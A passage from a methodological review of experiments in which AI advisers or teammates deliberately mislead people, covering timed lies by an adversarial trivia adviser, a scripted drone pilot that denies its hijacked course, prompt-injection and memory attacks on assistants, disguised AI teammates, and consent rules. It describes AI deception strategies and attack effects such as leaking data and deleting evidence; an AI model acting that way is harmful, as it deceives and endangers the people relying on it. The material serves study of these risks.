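In the last round, the team's trust has no further use, so the AI has no reason to hold back from lying. The AI did lie more aggressively towards the end, according to *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), which studies whether a language model can spot the attack from the same teams' records. The AI attacked in 260 of the 375 adversarial rounds, or 69%.

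The program chooses whether to lie only when the team is split. To keep the calculation manageable, Musaffar and colleagues had the AI give the right answer whenever all three players were right, and a wrong one whenever all three were wrong. When it lies to a split team, it sides with the player who has the best record so far, provided that player is wrong in this round. The lie then has a credible human supporter, who may argue for it in the chat while the AI stays silent.

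All this requires information that a real attacker might not have. The program sees the players' private answers before it gives its own, and it always has access to the right answer. The players also have to learn the right answer after each round, or their trust won't follow the record the program is tracking.

### What the attacks did to the teams

Musaffar and colleagues projected the teams' scores for the last 15 rounds from their average in the first 10, then compared the projections with the actual scores. Teams scored below the projection with both attackers, but the drop was statistically significant only for the 13 teams that faced the network-based attacker (p < 0.01). For the 12 teams that faced the formula-based attacker, a drop at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight even if the attack had no effect (p = 0.12). The abstract's claim that both attackers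 "can effectively harm the human team" is stronger than this evidence supports.

Papernotes gives the drops as 24% for the network-based attacker and 15% for the formula-based one. These percentages are second-hand, and the 2025 paper reports the damage only in charts and p-values.

The difference between the two attackers was also significant (p < 0.05), but its cause is unclear. The attackers used different trust models, planning horizons and measures of harm, and one may also have lied more often than the other. The paper does not mention assigning teams to attackers at random or specify whether the tests treated each team or each round as a separate observation. The 195 round scores are not independent, because they come from 13 teams that each played 15 rounds.

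Trust in the AI fell during the attack. Under the network-based attacker, players placed steadily fewer points on whichever answer the AI had chosen (p < 0.001 for the trend), but the decline was weak under the formula-based attacker. Players hardly adjusted to one another, and did not learn to favour their best teammate or discount their worst. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that the players may have been too similar in skill to tell apart, or that the AI lowered the best player's reputation by agreeing with that player when both were wrong.

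The attacker that did more damage also lost trust faster, which counts against the idea that the AI succeeded by protecting its reputation. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that people learn to distrust a bad adviser, but only after much of the harm is done.

### No team kept an honest AI

Musaffar, Singh and Bullo confirm that all 25 teams had the honest AI first and the adversarial one second. No team played all 25 rounds with an honest AI, so the measured drop combines the effect of the attack with the effect of anything else that changed between the first ten rounds and the last 15, such as boredom or growing familiarity with the game.

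The explanation that tired players answered worse looks weak, because their own accuracy doesn't appear to have fallen. The paper's breakdown by difficulty covers 375 questions, as many as 15 of the teams would have answered. Average accuracy, which appears to be the players' own, works out at about 42% in the first ten rounds and 45% in the last 15, and the mix of easy, medium and hard questions barely changed. Players might still have become careless in sharing out their points, and only a group with an honest AI could rule that out. Papernotes reports that trust in the AI rose during the honest phase, which suggests that it wasn't already falling when the lies began.

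A larger problem is that the experiment can't separate the effect of clever timing from the effect of bad advice. If every attack was a wrong answer, the AI's accuracy fell from 75% to 31% at most. If the players ignored everything they had learned and always gave each of the four members a quarter of their points, the team would average 1.51 points a round with players who are right 42% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time. With the AI's accuracy at 31%, the average would be 1.18, a drop of 22%. That is close to the 24% that Papernotes gives for the better attacker, even though the calculation involves no planning, trust model or choice of whom to side with.

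This rough arithmetic doesn't prove that the timing was useless, since an AI that timed its lies less carefully might have lost the team's trust sooner and done less harm. But replacing a good adviser with a bad one could account for most of the damage. Some of the damage may have come from losing correct advice rather than from being misled. If the players' errors were independent, all three would be wrong in about a fifth of rounds. In those rounds an honest AI would often have been right and earned the team some points, whereas the adversarial AI never did.

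When the players all agree, the rules make the AI right if they are right and wrong if they are wrong. The team then scores 3 if everyone is right and 0 if everyone is wrong, however the players share out their points. Comparing the rounds in which the AI lied with those in which it told the truth would therefore make its influence look very large. An experimenter should compare whole phases, or only the rounds in which the players disagreed.

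Two more groups of teams would settle most of this. The first would keep the honest AI for all 25 rounds, which would show how scores drift without an attack. The second would get as many lies as the attacked teams, but at times unrelated to its own play. The simplest way to do this is to pair each team in the second group with an attacked team and have the AI lie to both in the same rounds. If the attacked teams still did worse, the difference would show how much more harm the AI does by choosing when to lie.

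### Language models given the same records

Musaffar and colleagues also tested whether language models would divide the points more wisely. They used records of the human games and four models (GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, all from early 2025 or before). For each round, a model received the history of who had been right and wrong, the current answers and the players' chat, then divided 100 points among the three players and the AI adviser. The researchers withheld the questions because the models had probably learned the answers in training. However, the sample prompt includes the text of the players' answers, so a model could sometimes have guessed the question.

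Over the 25 rounds, DeepSeek-R1 scored slightly higher than the human teams, and the other three models scored slightly lower. All four models scored significantly lower in the adversarial phase, even though their instructions, unlike those given to the human players, warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose.

Scores fell the most for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models that reason step by step before answering. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that an early error may grow as the reasoning proceeds, but also note that these models had the highest scores before the attack and so had further to fall. The chat logs noticeably helped GPT-4o mini, while giving it the full history instead of the last three rounds made little difference. The players' conversation seems to have contained clues about who was right that their past results did not.

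Because the models worked from recordings, the AI had timed its lies for the human teams and could not adapt them to the models' trust. The drop in the models' scores is ambiguous in the same way as the drop in the humans' scores, since anyone who gives some points to an adviser will lose some when that adviser gets worse.

### When the attacker wants people to stop trusting the AI

The trivia attacker uses up people's trust to mislead them. An attacker can also try to destroy that trust, so that people reject an AI that is nearly always right. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, studied this with 225 people who worked alone and online, identifying birds in photographs with the help of an image classifier that was 96% accurate.

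Each person entered a first answer, saw the classifier's answer and then gave a final one. In five of the first 16 photographs, the researchers added faint noise that made the classifier name the wrong species. For some participants these five were chosen at random, and for others they were photographs on which people tend to be confident. Lu and colleagues judged confidence by how often people agreed on the species in a pilot study, where 179 people identified birds without help. The last ten photographs had no added noise, and the classifier was right on all of them.

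On those last ten, participants who had seen the classifier fail on photographs that people find easy agreed with it less often than those who had seen it fail on random ones (p = 0.031). The effect was small, since the timing of the attacks explained about 2% of the variation between people. The difference in reported trust was just short of significant (p = 0.07), and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave up their own first answer for the classifier's. Whether the wrong species was random or the one the classifier considered least likely also made no clear difference.

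Every participant saw five attacks, so this experiment also lacks a comparison group that saw none, and it can't show how much the attacks reduced trust overall. The comparison between attack timings is sound because participants were randomly assigned to them.

The two attackers make their errors in opposite situations. Lu and colleagues' attacker benefits from a mistake that people are sure to notice, so its harm has to be measured by how often people reject right answers. The trivia attacker lies when the players disagree and one of them already believes the wrong answer, and it avoids contradicting a team that is unanimously right. Its harm has to be measured by how often people accept wrong answers. A safeguard that simply makes people more suspicious would help against the trivia attacker, but it would also lead people to reject more right answers, which is the harm Lu and colleagues'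 attacker is designed to cause.

Lu and colleagues then designed a planner that estimates a person's hidden level of trust from each decision to accept or reject the AI's answer. It attacks when the expected loss of trust outweighs the downside of attacking, such as the risk of discovery. They tested it only on simulated people. The planner did about as well as attacking every time when the downside was small, and about as well as never attacking when it was large. It beat the simpler strategies when the downside was moderate. In the first test, the simulated people followed the same kind of trust model that the planner used to predict them, which gave it an advantage it would not have with real people. It also did best in a second test with two invented types of person, one sceptical of AI and the other willing to rely on it unless it was obviously wrong.

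## Placing a compromised or disguised AI inside a team's conversation

The trivia AI posted one answer per round and did not take part in the players' chat, so the researchers knew everything it would contribute. An AI that joins the conversation can also give reasons, answer objections and pass itself off as a person. The deception is then harder to hold constant, because the AI's messages depend on what people type to it.

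Suppose the luggage software can exchange messages with Ruth, Omar and Piet. It puts a red frame around the hairdryer, and Ruth objects that it's only a hairdryer. The software falsely replies that the coil of cable is wired to the metal casing. A second team gets the same bag and nobody objects, so that team sees only the frame. Both teams have had the same wrong-cue trial, but Ruth's team has had to deal with two false claims and the other team only one.

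Teams that argue the most will hear the most false arguments from the AI. If they do well, they may have been sceptical from the start. If they do badly, the extra arguments may have worn them down, or the bag may have already confused them. Sorting teams by how much the AI said can't separate these explanations. The experimenter should instead randomly assign teams to a misleading or an honest AI and compare all the teams in each group, however much the AI said to them.

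### Scripts, hidden operators and language models

Experimenters can write the AI's messages in advance and send them at set moments, have a hidden person type them (the Wizard of Oz method), or give a language model secret instructions and let it write its own.

| Method | Control over what the AI says | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed script | Complete | Poor as soon as someone asks a question the script doesn't cover | Exact |
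| Hidden operator | High if the operator keeps to a set vocabulary | Can handle any question, but may be more capable than real software | Depends on the operator's training and stamina |
| Prompted language model | Partial, since it may drop the false claim or add others | Has the fluency and faults of a real AI | Same instructions for every team, but different wording each time |

The methods can be combined. A hidden operator can follow a script until someone asks an unexpected question, or experimenters can give a language model a fixed false claim and let it generate the wording of its defense. With a commercial model, the experimenter should record the exact version, because the company may change or withdraw it before anyone repeats the study.

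Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir and colleagues at Arizona State University have used hidden operators in a simulator based on the ground station of the US Air Force's Predator drone. Three teammates coordinate by text chat to photograph targets. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the aircraft, and the photographer sets the camera and asks the pilot for changes in height or speed. In *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir (2019) summarizes three experiments in which the pilot was an AI or was presented as one.

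One of them shows how a hidden operator can be too skilled to stand in for a real program. Ten teams flew with a pilot program built on ACT-R, a framework for modelling human thought, and ten with an ordinary participant as pilot. Another ten had a trained researcher who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moment. The researcher's teams performed better than both other groups and overcame more of the problems the experimenters introduced. The program could not understand ambiguous messages and sometimes malfunctioned when it received them. An operator who behaved like that researcher would make the program seem a better teammate than it was.

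The label "AI" may also change how a team works. In an earlier experiment, all 20 teams had a human pilot, but the researchers told the other two members of ten teams that the pilot was synthetic, without the pilot's knowledge. Those teams liked the pilot more and offered it more suggestions, but they planned less and photographed targets less efficiently. Demir attributes the difference to what the members believed about the pilot. However, some of it could come from having met the pilot, since members of the other ten teams all met while signing their consent forms, while those told the pilot was synthetic never saw the person. Keeping the pilot out of sight in both groups would have removed that possibility.

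### The hijacked pilot

In the third experiment, the supposed AI turned against its team. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2019) describes 22 teams, in each of which two participants served as navigator and photographer. A trained experimenter in another room played the pilot, which participants believed was a synthetic agent.

The operator followed a script and used a restricted vocabulary close to that of the earlier pilot program. Participants had "cheat sheets" with examples of messages the pilot could understand. These limits kept the pilot's behaviour similar from team to team and may also have helped to hide the attack. According to *The Complex Dynamics of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2018), another report on this research, participants knew that the pilot had limited communication abilities, so they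 had an innocent explanation for a strange reply.

Each team flew ten missions of up to 40 minutes, spread over two seven-hour sessions a week or two apart. From the second mission on, the experimenters introduced faults at chosen targets. In some, a screen lost information or showed it wrongly. In others, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what the team needed. Teams had about 400 seconds to deal with each fault.

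The hijack happened once, in the last ten minutes of the final mission. The pilot flew towards a waypoint in enemy territory while denying that this was the destination. To recover, the navigator or photographer had to notice that the aircraft was off its route and report it by chat to "intelligence". An experimenter played this role and would then abort the mission. During training, the experimenters had shown the navigator this waypoint and said that the team should avoid it and report any move towards it, but they had not warned the navigator that the pilot would deny heading there.

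Demir reports that teams handled the hijack poorly, worse than they handled the display faults or the pilot's misunderstandings. The summary doesn't give the number of teams that recovered. It also lists 20 teams, while McNeese and colleagues report 22 for what appears to be the same experiment.

The poor result doesn't prove the pilot's denial was especially persuasive. The hijack always came at the end of a seven-hour day, during the most demanding mission, and called for a response the teams had not needed before. No team flew the same mission with a pilot that went off course and admitted it, so the experiment can't separate the harm done by the denial from the harm done by the wrong turn.

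One hijack per team also gives very little data. If half of 22 teams recovered, for example, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. In *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021) left the hijack out of their analysis because it happened only once.

### What the teams that recovered did differently

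Demir and colleagues write that teams overcame display faults when all three members exchanged information about the target. The humans had to give the pilot "continuous and persistent information" to recover from the pilot's own faults or from the hijack.

Under the experiment's rules, a team recovers by alerting intelligence, which takes a single message. Repeatedly correcting a hijacked pilot might help people realize that something is wrong, but it might also waste the few minutes they have. Experimenters should decide beforehand what counts as recovery, and separately record when someone first notices the problem, challenges the AI and reports it.

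Demir also compares a strong and a weak team during the final mission. The strong team overcame every failure, including the hijack, and each of its members sent messages more often during the failures than the weak team's members did. The weak team overcame only the display fault. Its navigator took no part in the chat while the pilot was misunderstanding messages, and its photographer either failed to anticipate what the others needed during the hijack or didn't know it was happening. Sending more messages may have helped the strong team notice problems, but people also send more messages once they have noticed one. A comparison of two teams chosen for their contrasting scores can't separate these explanations.

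To compare the teams' communication, the researchers marked whether each member sent at least one message in each minute, then calculated how often the same patterns recurred. The resulting measure, called determinism, runs from 0% for a pattern that never repeats to 100% for one that repeats perfectly. The strong team scored 48% and the weak team 54%. Demir calls the strong team "more rigid", although its lower score means that its pattern was less repetitive. The summary elsewhere associates flexible communication with overcoming more failures, which matches the scores but not Demir's description. A six-point difference between two teams is weak evidence.

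The measure also ignores what people wrote, so finding out which messages lead to recovery requires reading them. A minute in which the navigator warns that the aircraft is heading for enemy territory counts the same as one in which the navigator sends a routine altitude.

McNeese and colleagues measured trust with a questionnaire after missions 4 and 10. Trust in the pilot fell in low-, medium- and high-performing teams, and was lowest in the low-performing ones. The second questionnaire came after the hijack and many other faults, so it can't show how much the lie reduced trust. The results also don't show that low trust made teams perform badly. Participants saw their own scores beside the average of earlier teams after every mission, so a poor score may have led them to blame the pilot.

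### A compromised assistant with one user

In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tampered with real AI assistants, whereas the operator in the aircraft experiment pretended to be a hijacked AI. They built the assistants on a language model and gave people ordinary jobs to do with them, using realistic inboxes, CVs and computer code. The 303 participants worked alone, so the study tested individual users, not teams. Each participant received three of nine scenarios, all of which contained an attack.

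| The user's task | Effect of the tampering |
|---|---|
| Write a cover letter | Hidden white text put an odd spelling, "Universität", in the letter |
| Choose the best job candidate | Invisible instructions in one CV inflated that candidate's ranking |
| Write a medical report | The patient's depression score came out dangerously high |
| Assess a candidate's code | A planted comment led to a flawed assessment |
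| Answer a question from the web | The assistant stopped searching and invented its citations |
| Find a software library | The assistant recommended a malicious package |
| Book appointments and travel | Private information leaked from an unrelated task |
| Review and answer emails | The assistant sent out private information and deleted the evidence |
| Choose a form of transport | An inflated price made a rival company look worse |

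In the first five cases, the attack was a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the assistant reads while doing its job. In the next four, the attack altered the assistant's memory or the description of one of its tools.

Afterwards, a neutral question asked participants whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the assistant's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. By this generous standard, the rate was 8.6% for people who had seen only a general warning at the start, 20.0% for those who saw a small reminder with every reply, and 25.0% for those whose work stopped for an alert when the output was suspicious. Overall, the rate was 14.1%, and only 2.7% correctly explained the attack.

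Li and colleagues describe the 8.6% as a share of participants, but it is probably a share of scenarios. Elsewhere, the paper reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. The figures are compatible if each person had three chances to notice something and the 28% counts everyone who did so at least once. Citations of the study should specify whether they mean scenarios or participants, because reading the 8.6% as a share of participants would suggest that one person in twelve noticed something, rather than more than one in four.

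The comparison between warnings also has problems. The paper describes three randomly assigned groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. If the tables are right, the groups were very unequal in size, and it matters how people ended up in each one. People who saw the interrupting alert had also been warned that something might be wrong, so those who later reported something unusual may only have been remembering the alert. No group used an untampered assistant, so the study can't show how often people would have answered "yes" or "unsure" about one that was working properly.

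Even so, participants missed about three-quarters of the attacks after an alert had interrupted them. The alerts seem to have worked best where the output was easy to check. For the cover letter, the noticing rate rose from 6.3% with the general warning to 40% with alerts, and for the web search it rose from 9.8% to 50%. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel choice and from 9.3% to 15% for email. If the tables' group sizes are right, only about 20 people did each task with alerts, so 15% is about three people.

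Some participants had little chance of noticing anything. A misspelled word is visible on the page, but an assistant that sends a private email and then deletes it leaves its user almost nothing to see. An average across these attacks therefore reflects the mix of attacks as much as people's vigilance. The main measure also records what people said they noticed, not what they did. Someone might have found the ranking of job candidates odd and hired the top one anyway, or noticed nothing and hired somebody else.

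Li and colleagues report an "Expert's Paradox", in which people with technical expertise did worse than general users. With the general warning, detection rates were 6.8% for 69 experts and 9.6% for 114 others. By a rough calculation, this gap could easily arise by chance. Participants who trusted the assistant less during the task noticed more attacks (23.2% against 7.0%), but spotting a fault also lowers trust in the assistant, so this doesn't establish that distrust protected them.

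A team has more people who might notice an attack. If three members each had an independent 8.6% chance of noticing it, at least one would notice about 24% of the time. But an attack that is well hidden from one member is probably well hidden from the others, and anyone who notices it still has to speak up and convince the team.

### Teammates who are secretly AI

Yan and colleagues studied something closer to that second problem by including undisclosed AI members in group chats. Their 905 participants were in 572 groups, each with up to two AIs. Supportive AIs sent encouraging messages that sought consensus, while contrarian AIs questioned and disagreed. In 266 of the 572 groups, one person chatted with two AIs, which could be both supportive, both contrarian, or one of each. The results from these groups show how a person reacts to two disguised AIs, but not how people in a team influence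 one another.

Participants had limited ability to recognize the AIs. Contrarian AIs lowered the quality of the discussion and psychological safety, which is people's sense that they can speak freely without being embarrassed or punished. Supportive AIs improved the discussion without changing psychological safety. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for differences in how well people could tell AIs from humans.

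The researchers excluded 67 people who sent fewer than five messages and whose messages averaged under 20 characters, which may have affected these results. If contrarian AIs made some people go quiet, this rule would have removed those who reacted most strongly and made the effect look smaller. Experimenters could avoid this by screening for inattention before participants meet the AI.

The main lesson for research on wrong information is that an AI teammate's manner may affect whether people speak up. Ruth can protect her team from a false red frame only if she is willing to contradict the others, and an unpleasant teammate may make her less willing, whether or not it is right about the hairdryer. A supportive AI might be more dangerous when it is wrong, because people may be reluctant to challenge a friendly colleague. A contrarian AI, however, might break up a mistaken consensus. The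 experiment can't settle any of this, because the AIs had no planned errors to catch. It also had no group in which people knew that a teammate was an AI, so it can't show whether the disguise made the AIs more influential.

To find out, a researcher could vary both the disguise and the advice in one experiment. Only half the teams would know that one member was an AI. Within each half, the AI would argue for the right answer in some teams and a wrong one in others, always in the same manner. If the disguise makes false claims more persuasive, the gap in results between teams given right and wrong advice will be wider among those that don't know. The researcher would also have to justify hiding the AI, since doing so affects participants' consent as well as the study's design.

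### Checking what the AI actually said

A fixed red frame is wrong on every trial where it is scheduled to be, but a language model may fail to follow its instructions, drop the false claim when someone objects, or make a mistake on a trial where it should be right. The experimenter therefore has to test the AI before the study and read its messages afterwards.

Li and colleagues ran their attacks repeatedly before recruiting participants. The attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time with GPT-4o, and more than 93.3% of the time with every model they tried. In a study of 40 luggage teams with 12 wrong cues each, 480 in total, a 98.9% success rate would mean about five failures and a 93.3% rate about 32. A test with no human in the conversation may also overestimate the success rate, since a participant who keeps objecting can push the model in directions the test didn't cover.

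Yan and colleagues analysed the words in their AIs' messages and found that the supportive and contrarian AIs differed in emotional and social language, as intended. These differences partly explained the effect on discussion quality, but most of the effect on psychological safety remained unexplained. Counting words works well for checking tone, but somebody has to read the transcript to check facts, such as whether an AI told a team that a hairdryer was a weapon.

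In the luggage study, the reader would go through every wrong-cue trial and record whether the AI made the planned false claim before the team gave its final answer, how many times it defended the claim, and whether it backed down. The reader should also note any hint at the right answer and anything that gave the experiment away. A second person should do the same independently, and neither should know whether the team judged the bag correctly, because that could affect their judgement of how convincing the AI was. They should also check a sample of the trials where the AI was supposed to be right, because unplanned errors there would make the honest AI less accurate than reported.

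The main analysis should keep every trial in the group to which it was assigned, even if the trial failed. If the AI backed down because Ruth argued well, dropping the trial removes one of the team's successes and makes people look more gullible than they are. A separate analysis can show how much the failures matter. If they are common, the AI needs better instructions and another pilot test, because no choice of analysis can make up for them.

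It is easier to limit the AI's freedom from the start. For each wrong cue, the experimenter can write one false claim, one reason for it and one reply to an objection, and instruct the model to repeat itself briefly if anyone presses further. Teams would still hear different amounts from the AI, but none would face a long stream of new arguments. These limits make the AI worse at deceiving than it could be. They are acceptable in a study of whether teams catch errors, but would be a poor choice for a study of how persuasive an AI can become.

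Hidden operators also need checking. The aircraft experiment involved up to 147 hours of missions, long enough for an operator to become quicker, more tired or more sympathetic to the teams. Comparing the operator's messages and response times for the first few teams and the last few would reveal such a change. The ratings of the teams may also be biased, because the experimenters who ran the simulation and triggered the failures rated the teams' behaviour as it happened and knew when to expect trouble. Independent raters could have worked from the chat logs without knowing which failure was coming.

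### Asking what people suspected

Transcripts don't show whether participants believed the cover story, so the experimenter has to ask them before explaining the deception, as in the luggage pilot. The experimenter should ask each person separately so that one member's suspicion doesn't spread to the others.

The order of the questions matters because asking "Was one of your teammates an AI?" suggests the idea to people who had never considered it. It's better to ask first what the person thought the study was about, then whether anything seemed unusual, and only then about the AI directly. Li and colleagues used the second kind of question, which shows whether an attack stood out but may miss people who thought it too minor to mention. Yan and colleagues asked directly whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option.

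Participants' direct answers about which teammates are AI should be compared with how often they mistake humans for AI. If they label 30% of the AIs and 30% of the humans as AI, they are doing no better than guessing. Yan and colleagues used a score that accounts for both rates, but they could calculate it for only 871 of the 905 participants because the rest gave display names that didn't match the ones in the chat. Recording teammates' names automatically would avoid that loss.

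Studies that use a hidden operator to play the AI should check whether participants suspected it was a person. The aircraft researchers asked participants a few questions about how humanlike the pilot seemed, but someone can find software humanlike without suspecting that a person is typing its messages. A direct question at the end of the study would check for that suspicion.

The experimenter shouldn't exclude people just for doubting the AI, since that doubt is part of the result. Before collecting data, the experimenter should set a rule for handling people who guess that someone planted the errors, then report the results with and without them. People in the honest-AI group should answer the same questions, because some of them will also suspect a trick.

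## Consent, cover stories and debriefing

Nobody can give fully informed consent to a test of whether they will catch planned errors. If Omar knew that the frame on bag 31 would be wrong, he would ignore it, and the trial would not test whether he catches the error. The experimenter has to hide which frames will be wrong, but can choose whether to hide anything else.

### How much researchers conceal

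The mildest cover story is to tell participants that the AI makes mistakes, as Baker and colleagues did when they told their drone operators that the AI behind the coloured markers was not perfect. This let the operators consent to using a fallible aid, but not to using one whose errors the researchers had arranged. The warning did little to undermine the experiment, because operators still followed many of the wrong markers, but telling them which markers were wrong would have defeated its purpose.

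A researcher can also leave the AI's accuracy out of the instructions. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested the effect of this omission in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. In their first experiment, 175 students did the tissue-sample task from the earlier study, again with a fictitious AI. One group read only that the system "offers recommendations to help doctors to classify tissue samples". A second group also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and a third that 80% were correct.

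On images the AI got wrong, students who weren't told its accuracy made errors 29% of the time, compared with 20% for those told "80% correct" and 13% for those told "20% wrong". Only the gap between 29% and 13% was statistically significant, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. Telling participants the error rate can therefore shrink the effect a researcher wants to study. Withholding it is easier to defend when the tool's real users wouldn't know it either.

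The line about helping doctors was also untrue, since the system did not exist. Presenting a simulated AI as a real product is more deceptive than withholding information, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment were told something similar. They could not consent to using their professional judgement on a product that nobody had built. They might have taken the AI less seriously if the researchers had called it a simulation, but using a real one would have meant giving up control of the errors.

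*The AI that wasn't* (Collins, 2025), a draft blog post on deception in human-AI experiments, gives an example of each choice. Buçinca and colleagues made up the output of an AI that picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in photographs of meals. They set its accuracy at 75%, saying they wanted to control the type and number of errors. Lai and colleagues built a working system that classified online comments and highlighted the words behind each decision. An easier compromise is to collect real mistakes from an existing AI and show them more often than they normally occur. The researcher can then truthfully call the output real, but must not imply that the selection is typical.

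Some researchers also state a false accuracy figure. Collins describes a 2022 experiment in which Rastogi and colleagues told participants that an AI was 85% accurate, when it was right on 70.8% of the data used to train it and 66.5% of the test data. They chose the 15 practice trials to match the false figure. Participants had no good way to detect the lie, because 12 right answers out of 15 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 55% to 93%.

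Rastogi and colleagues argued that the gap was realistic because an AI often does worse on new cases than on the ones its makers tested. That is a good reason to study misplaced trust, but it doesn't show that they needed to lie. They could have truthfully said that the AI was right on about 85% of the practice trials and let participants draw the wrong conclusion themselves. This would still mislead people, though perhaps with a weaker effect.

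Finally, researchers can hide that a teammate is an AI. Yan and colleagues described their study to participants as an online collaboration activity and did not mention that group members might be artificial. Participants therefore had no chance to object to sharing their thoughts with a machine or being contradicted by one programmed to disagree. If they had known, they might have spent the ten minutes trying to spot the AI. Researchers could instead tell everyone that some groups include an AI, without saying which. People in all-human groups would become suspicious too, but the comparison between groups would remain fair.

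This order reflects how much the researchers conceal, but more concealment doesn't always cause more harm. A false accuracy figure could affect a doctor's later decisions more than a short chat with a disguised AI would.

### What the rules allow

Psychologists in the United States work under the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). Defiance College's *Institutional Review Board Materials* and Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* reproduce parts of its standard on deception, numbered 8.07, which has three requirements:

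- The study's significant scientific, educational or applied value must justify the deception, and no effective alternative without deception may be feasible.
- Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
- They must explain the deception as early as feasible, preferably when the person's participation ends and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also let people withdraw their data.

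If the participants are students on one campus, those who finish first could tell later ones about the wrong frames. The standard permits the experimenter to prevent this by delaying the debriefing until the last team has finished. A better solution is to run the sessions close together, debrief each team right after its session and ask its members to keep quiet until a stated date.

The American Psychological Association is revising its ethics code. The draft *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) keeps participants' right to withdraw their data and the ban on deception that foreseeably causes pain or severe distress. It no longer separately states that the research must have significant value, only that researchers could not achieve its value without deception. Public comment closed in March 2025, and the revision was still under discussion at the association's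 August 2026 convention, according to its convention programme *Ethics Committee Presents*.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (45 CFR 46) applies to research that a US federal agency conducts, funds or regulates, whatever the researcher's discipline. It offers two routes for a study with a cover story.

Section 46.104 exempts "benign behavioral interventions" with adults from most of the requirements. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm, and the researcher must have no reason to think people will find it offensive or embarrassing. The section lists playing an online game as an example. If the study deceives people about its nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if they agree beforehand to be unaware of these or misled about them. *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017),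 by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, explains that the exemption is for research where review by an institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee for studies on people, would probably add little protection.

The luggage study could qualify for the exemption if its participants were students. A study that shows radiologists their own mistakes might not, because they could find it embarrassing. The exemption also requires researchers to either record answers so that nobody can readily identify the participants, show that a leak would not damage participants' jobs or reputations, or have an IRB carry out a limited review of the privacy arrangements.

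The other route, section 46.116(f), lets an IRB approve a consent form that omits or alters some of the usual information. The study must involve no more than minimal risk and be impracticable without the change, and the change must not harm participants' rights or welfare. Whenever appropriate, researchers must give participants further information afterwards. This debriefing requirement is weaker than standard 8.07, which always requires an explanation and a chance to withdraw data.

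An altered consent form must still tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. An IRB can remove this requirement only by waiving consent entirely. A radiologist would probably want to know that a study will measure their errors, so the experimenter should disclose this even if they hide which errors the AI will make.

Researchers in Britain look to the British Psychological Society's *Code of Human Research Ethics* (2021), which several universities quote in their own guidance. According to a passage in the University of Nottingham's *Ethics*, some research is impossible if participants know its focus in advance. The passage distinguishes withholding details of the hypothesis from giving people a false purpose, especially one that makes the study sound more harmless than it is. The University of St Andrews quotes a further test, under which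 deception is inappropriate if people are likely to respond with "discomfort, anger or objections" when they learn of it. Experimenters can check this beforehand by describing the whole plan to a few people like the intended participants and asking how they would feel.

### Why economists object

Experimental economists mostly refuse to deceive participants. Collins quotes the economist Andreas Ortmann, who wrote in 2019 that deception by false statements, or "acts of commission", is "factually banned in laboratory experimental economics". The ban is a social norm rather than a law, but some journals reject without review papers that break it. Economists generally accept withholding information. The University of Oxford's *Research Involving the Deception of Adult Participants* (2021) counts that as deception, so researchers from different fields can disagree about whether a study was deceptive.

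The economists' best argument against deception is that participants' trust is a shared resource, so one laboratory's lies can harm another's study. A researcher who truthfully tells people that an AI is right 80% of the time needs them to believe it, and they may not if another laboratory lied to them last month. This matters most online, where the same volunteers complete many studies. Suspicion can also spoil the deceptive study itself, since a participant who thinks the AI is fake no longer shows how people respond to AI advice.

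Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction reply that truthful methods can't answer some questions. If real luggage software made a dangerous mistake on one bag in 200, a team would have to inspect about 2,400 bags to encounter 12 mistakes, which would take 20 hours at half a minute per bag. A simulation can present as many mistakes in half an hour without putting passengers at risk. And a study of whether people treat a teammate differently when they believe it is human requires at least some participants to believe this mistakenly.

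The evidence on whether deception changes people's later behaviour is mixed. In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Jamison, Karlan and Schechter (2008) deceived some participants in one experiment and invited them back for another. They found differences in who returned and, to a lesser extent, in how people behaved, which they took as qualified support for economists' ban on deception. In *Much Ado About Deception*, Barrera and Simpson (2012) ran one experiment on people who had been deceived and another on people with only indirect exposure to deception. Neither suggested that deception made later results invalid. Both papers predate today's chatbots, so they can't show whether a fake AI in one study makes people doubt a real one in the next.

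The economists' case against deception is strong for false accuracy figures, because researchers can usually induce trust with true statements and a run of correct answers. It is weaker for hidden AI teammates, where the false belief is often what researchers are studying. In most experiments on planned errors, like Skitka's flight simulation, researchers only need to withhold information.

### The Reddit experiment

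Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on Reddit without asking users for consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, they posted AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change their mind. The accounts posed as people, including a male victim of statutory rape, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, the researchers used a second language model to guess the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that they could tailor the reply to that person.

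The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only afterwards, and the moderators told users in a post in April 2025. This post served as the debriefing, months after some of the conversations.

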